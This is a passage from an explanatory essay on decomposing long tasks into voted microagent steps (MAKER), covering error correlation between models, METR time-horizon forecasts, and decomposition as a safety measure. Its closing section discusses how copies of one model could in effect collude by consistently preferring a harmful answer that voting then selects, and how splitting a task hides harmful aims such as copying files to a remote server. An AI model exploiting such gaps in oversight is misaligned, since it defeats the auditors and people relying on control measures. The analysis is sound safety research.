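Errors that recur at the same point also appear in a different kind of task. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has language models carry out MD5, a standard procedure for computing a short fingerprint of a file, through a long series of tool calls that depend on earlier ones. One model tracks the state while others do the arithmetic. Voting removed almost all the arithmetic errors. Most failed runs were due to errors by the model tracking the state, including a skip from 40 to 48 that kept recurring at the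 same point.

### Would a mixture of models make fewer shared errors?

In a million-step task, even a tiny share of errors that recur across samples is too many. The simplest version of Anchan and Sen's model treats a fixed fraction of failures as common to all samples, so voting cannot remove them. At GPT-4.1 mini's calibrated error rate, a single pass through the 20-disk puzzle contains about 2,300 errors. If one in 2,300 were shared by all samples, the average run would contain one wrong decision even with voting.

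Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps differ between models. At n = 13, the distribution of errors over the steps differed more between any two models than between repeated samples from one model. Mixing models should therefore help, and Pushkin and Abbé propose doing so but did not try it.

Evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They estimated the correlation between voters' underlying tendencies to err, where 0 means the tendencies are independent and 1 means the same cases mislead both voters. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. For open-weight models from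 different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. By their formula, if voters are each right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of them will get about 14% of cases wrong, compared with 20% for one voter.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point more than the best single model. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that other models gave confidently.

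These figures probably understate how much mixing models could help MAKER. Both studies used yes-or-no questions, on which any two wrong answers are identical, and Kota gave all three models the same search results, which could mislead them in the same way. Many of the errors in Hanoi and Checkers Jumping are slips in reading or copying, and GPT-4.1 mini's slips on Hanoi were nearly independent even without a second model.

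Another option is to examine the reasoning when votes disagree. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues find the point where the agents' reasoning diverges and have another model judge which branch is sound. With small open models, this recovered the right answer in 65% of the school maths problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. MAKER discards the reasoning, although at step 10,241 the only disagreement was about which disk was on top of peg 2.

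Adding a second model could make voting work on a step that the first model usually gets wrong. Suppose that one model gets the step right 40% of the time, as before, and another gets it right 98% of the time. If each vote comes from one of the two at random, it has a 69% chance of being right. A lead of three votes then picks the right answer 92% of the time instead of 23%, and a lead of six does so 99% of the time, so extra votes would again favour the right answer. The second model would have hard steps of its own, and the mixture would fail wherever both models usually made the same mistake.

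## What does the result imply for AI forecasts and safety?

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. MAKER used repeated calls and voting to complete a million moves without an error, with a model that would normally make one within a few hundred. A similar gain on ordinary software work looks unlikely, because voting removes only errors that vary between attempts, and many failures on longer software tasks recur every time. If such a gain did occur, those forecasts would greatly underestimate progress.

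### How long a task can AI complete?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual measure, the time horizon. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an AI agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

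The 50% horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test such models, even after a January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

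METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending this trend, they calculated that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Growth has since sped up. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative, and the working-week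 horizon reported in November is close to her upper figure. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Long-range forecasts also depend on whether growth keeps accelerating. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors pointed to the model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Changing one assumption about acceleration moved the model's date for the first fully automated programmer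 from 2028 to 2050.

### The constant-error model

Suppose that every step of a task has the same chance of going wrong, 1 − p, and that any error ruins the task. The longest task that a system completes with probability q then has about

ln(1/q) / (1 − p)

steps. For GPT-4.1 mini on Hanoi, with an error rate of 0.0022, the 50% horizon is about 315 steps. The 80% horizon is about 100 steps, and the 99% horizon is fewer than five. A lead of three votes, with one wrong decision in 93 million, raises the 50% horizon to about 65 million steps and the 99% horizon to about 940,000, for three times as many calls.

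Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each such minute, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

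In Ord's model, horizons at high reliability follow the same trend with a delay. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the recent pace of 3.6 months, the delay would be slightly under two years. Nobody can check this directly yet. According to an estimate in the METR author's note, measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

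The evidence that METR's agents have a constant error rate is weak. Ord found that an exponential curve, which has one parameter fewer than METR's own curve, fitted the results about as well, but he did not test the fit formally. He also noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, close to the third expected under a constant error rate. Later figures of 20 and 55 minutes, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes from METR, give a ratio of 0.36. But the ratio depends heavily on the choice of curve. For recent models, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

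Two other findings conflict with the constant-error-rate model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. If the error rate were constant, an agent that succeeded on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks.

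Second, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant error rate, it would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on every task in that range. In six runs per task, METR's current practice, it should then have succeeded every time on at most 7% of tasks and failed every time on at most 5%. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a great deal in difficulty. Ord allows that each task could have its own constant error rate, but then a single half-life would no longer describe the agent.

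People seem to do better than a constant error rate would predict. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant error rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, but under his model doubling the length squares the success rate.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. The difference could also come from pooling people of different ability, since the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

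Studies of individual runs also disagree. The results in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* match a constant failure rate per segment almost exactly, while *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that accuracy fell as the run went on. Decomposition should help where a growing context causes the fall, as it did in Anchan and Sen's ledgers.

### Would voting lengthen METR's horizons?

A model's time horizon already depends on the system around it as well as on the model itself. METR runs each model inside a scaffold chosen to suit it, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work. METR could legitimately use a scaffold that repeated each step and took a vote. Forecasts based on METR's results would then include any improvement from voting.

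GPT-5's results suggest that voting could lengthen the time horizon only a little. If GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on the tasks it sometimes failed, then the tasks it always failed accounted for about two thirds of all its failures near its 50% horizon. If voting removed all the other failures, the success rate would rise from 50% to 67%, and by Ord's formula the 50% horizon would become 1.7 times as long. On Hanoi, the same formula gives a horizon about 200,000 times as long.

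This estimate could be too low. A task with unusually many steps might fail on every attempt because of a different random slip each time, and voting on each step could correct those slips. The estimate could also be too high, because two correct changes to a program rarely match, so they would split the vote.

Voting might lengthen time horizons more at 80% or 99% reliability. These horizons involve shorter tasks that the agent can usually do, so a larger share of its failures may be occasional slips. But if there were 2% of tasks at every length that the agent failed on every attempt, no amount of voting would give it a 99% horizon.

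The million-step run has little bearing on METR's measure, because the number of disk moves is a poor guide to human working time. The 20-disk puzzle is a short task by METR's standard, since METR generally gives people the same tools as the agents, and a programmer with a computer could print the whole solution within minutes. Moving the disks by hand, at one move a second and without sleep, would take a person 12 days.

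METR also excludes work that divides easily. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or model calls could work on them in parallel. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. MAKER works best when a step requires almost no knowledge of earlier steps. The horizon thus measures performance on the tasks that are hardest to divide into microagent calls.

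In such tasks, an agent can also run its program, see that a test fails and correct a mistake it made an hour earlier, and METR counts the attempt as a success. Success therefore depends on how often the agent makes errors that it never repairs. MAKER never revises earlier steps, so it must prevent every error that would spoil the result. However, *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking models to reconsider their answers can make them abandon correct ones.

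Everyday work is even harder than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on METR's tasks with data on how employees use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-based values from an index of other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain. OpenAI reports a gap in the same direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Voting would narrow the gap only to the extent that random slips cause it. It would not help an agent that lacked information about the project or had misunderstood the request.

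### An alternative to better models?

Meyerson and colleagues write that current language models have nearly all the raw intelligence they need, and that decomposition could let them solve problems on the scale of whole organisations even if the models don't keep improving.

The progress of 2026 came largely from better models. The longest measured horizon rose from about five hours in January to about a working week by November, although METR changed some of the tasks in between. Kwa and colleagues attributed the earlier growth to greater reliability, better reasoning, better tool use and the ability to adapt to mistakes. Of these, MAKER directly provides only reliability. It has been tested on Hanoi and on multiplication, neither of which resembles a week of software engineering.

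Better models would also make voting more valuable. Halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon of a single agent. With a lead of three votes, it multiplies the horizon by eight, because a wrong decision requires the wrong answer to get three votes ahead. Meyerson and colleagues call the two approaches "orthogonal", which fits the mathematics better than calling them alternatives.

Meyerson and colleagues' larger claim depends on whether important problems can be divided into steps that a model usually gets right, and whether anyone can find that division at an acceptable cost. They regard this as the central open question. They observe that any computation by a language model consists of tiny operations on a chip, and hope that a useful division exists somewhere between those operations and the whole problem. But the chip can work in such simple operations only because training has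 already produced the model it runs, so their existence doesn't show that people or models can find a plan of simple steps written in words.

MAKER's method would be difficult to apply to some of METR's new tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models are improving at this task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But voting seems unlikely to help, because the design that models propose most often may just be the most obvious one.

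### Is decomposition safer?

Meyerson and colleagues also argue that extreme decomposition would make powerful AI safer. An agent with one small job can observe and affect little of the world, so it is easier to confine and audit. Several agents working separately on the same step have less opportunity to collude. If small models can do most of the work, people can avoid some of the harmful behaviour that appears in more powerful ones. They add that small models with narrow tasks are less likely to become sentient and suffer.

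The MAKER paper did not test any of these claims. In the Hanoi run, the model had no incentive to misbehave and no way to do harm.

The way voting works suggests a limit to the argument about collusion. Voting treats a deliberately harmful answer like any other wrong one. If a model gave a harmful answer at random in one call out of a thousand, requiring a three-vote lead would almost always reject it. But a model that consistently preferred a harmful answer on a particular step would give it in most samples, and voting would select it. The agents would not need to communicate, since they are copies of the same model reading the same prompt. Using several models would help only if they did not share the preference.

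An agent given only its own step can't pursue a hidden plan across the whole task, but it also can't detect that the task is harmful. A routine that copies files to a remote server could be part of a backup system or a theft, and a model given only the instruction to write that routine has no reason to refuse.

A single step would be easy to audit, but auditing the whole million-step run would be hard because it produced about 1.7 billion tokens at the projected answer length, far more than people could read. An automatic checker could compare each answer with its instructions, but it would not detect a fault in the instructions.

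People wrote those instructions for Hanoi, but Meyerson and colleagues want to automate this step, as they did in their multiplication test. The agent that first divides the task must see all of it, and its choices shape the instructions of every agent below it. Because this work requires insight, developers would probably give it to their most capable model, which would bring back the risk that using small models was supposed to avoid.

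Concentrating the plan in a few decisions makes human review more practical, because people could read a few dozen divisions of a task but not a million steps. But the review would protect them only if they could tell from the plan what all the steps would do together.
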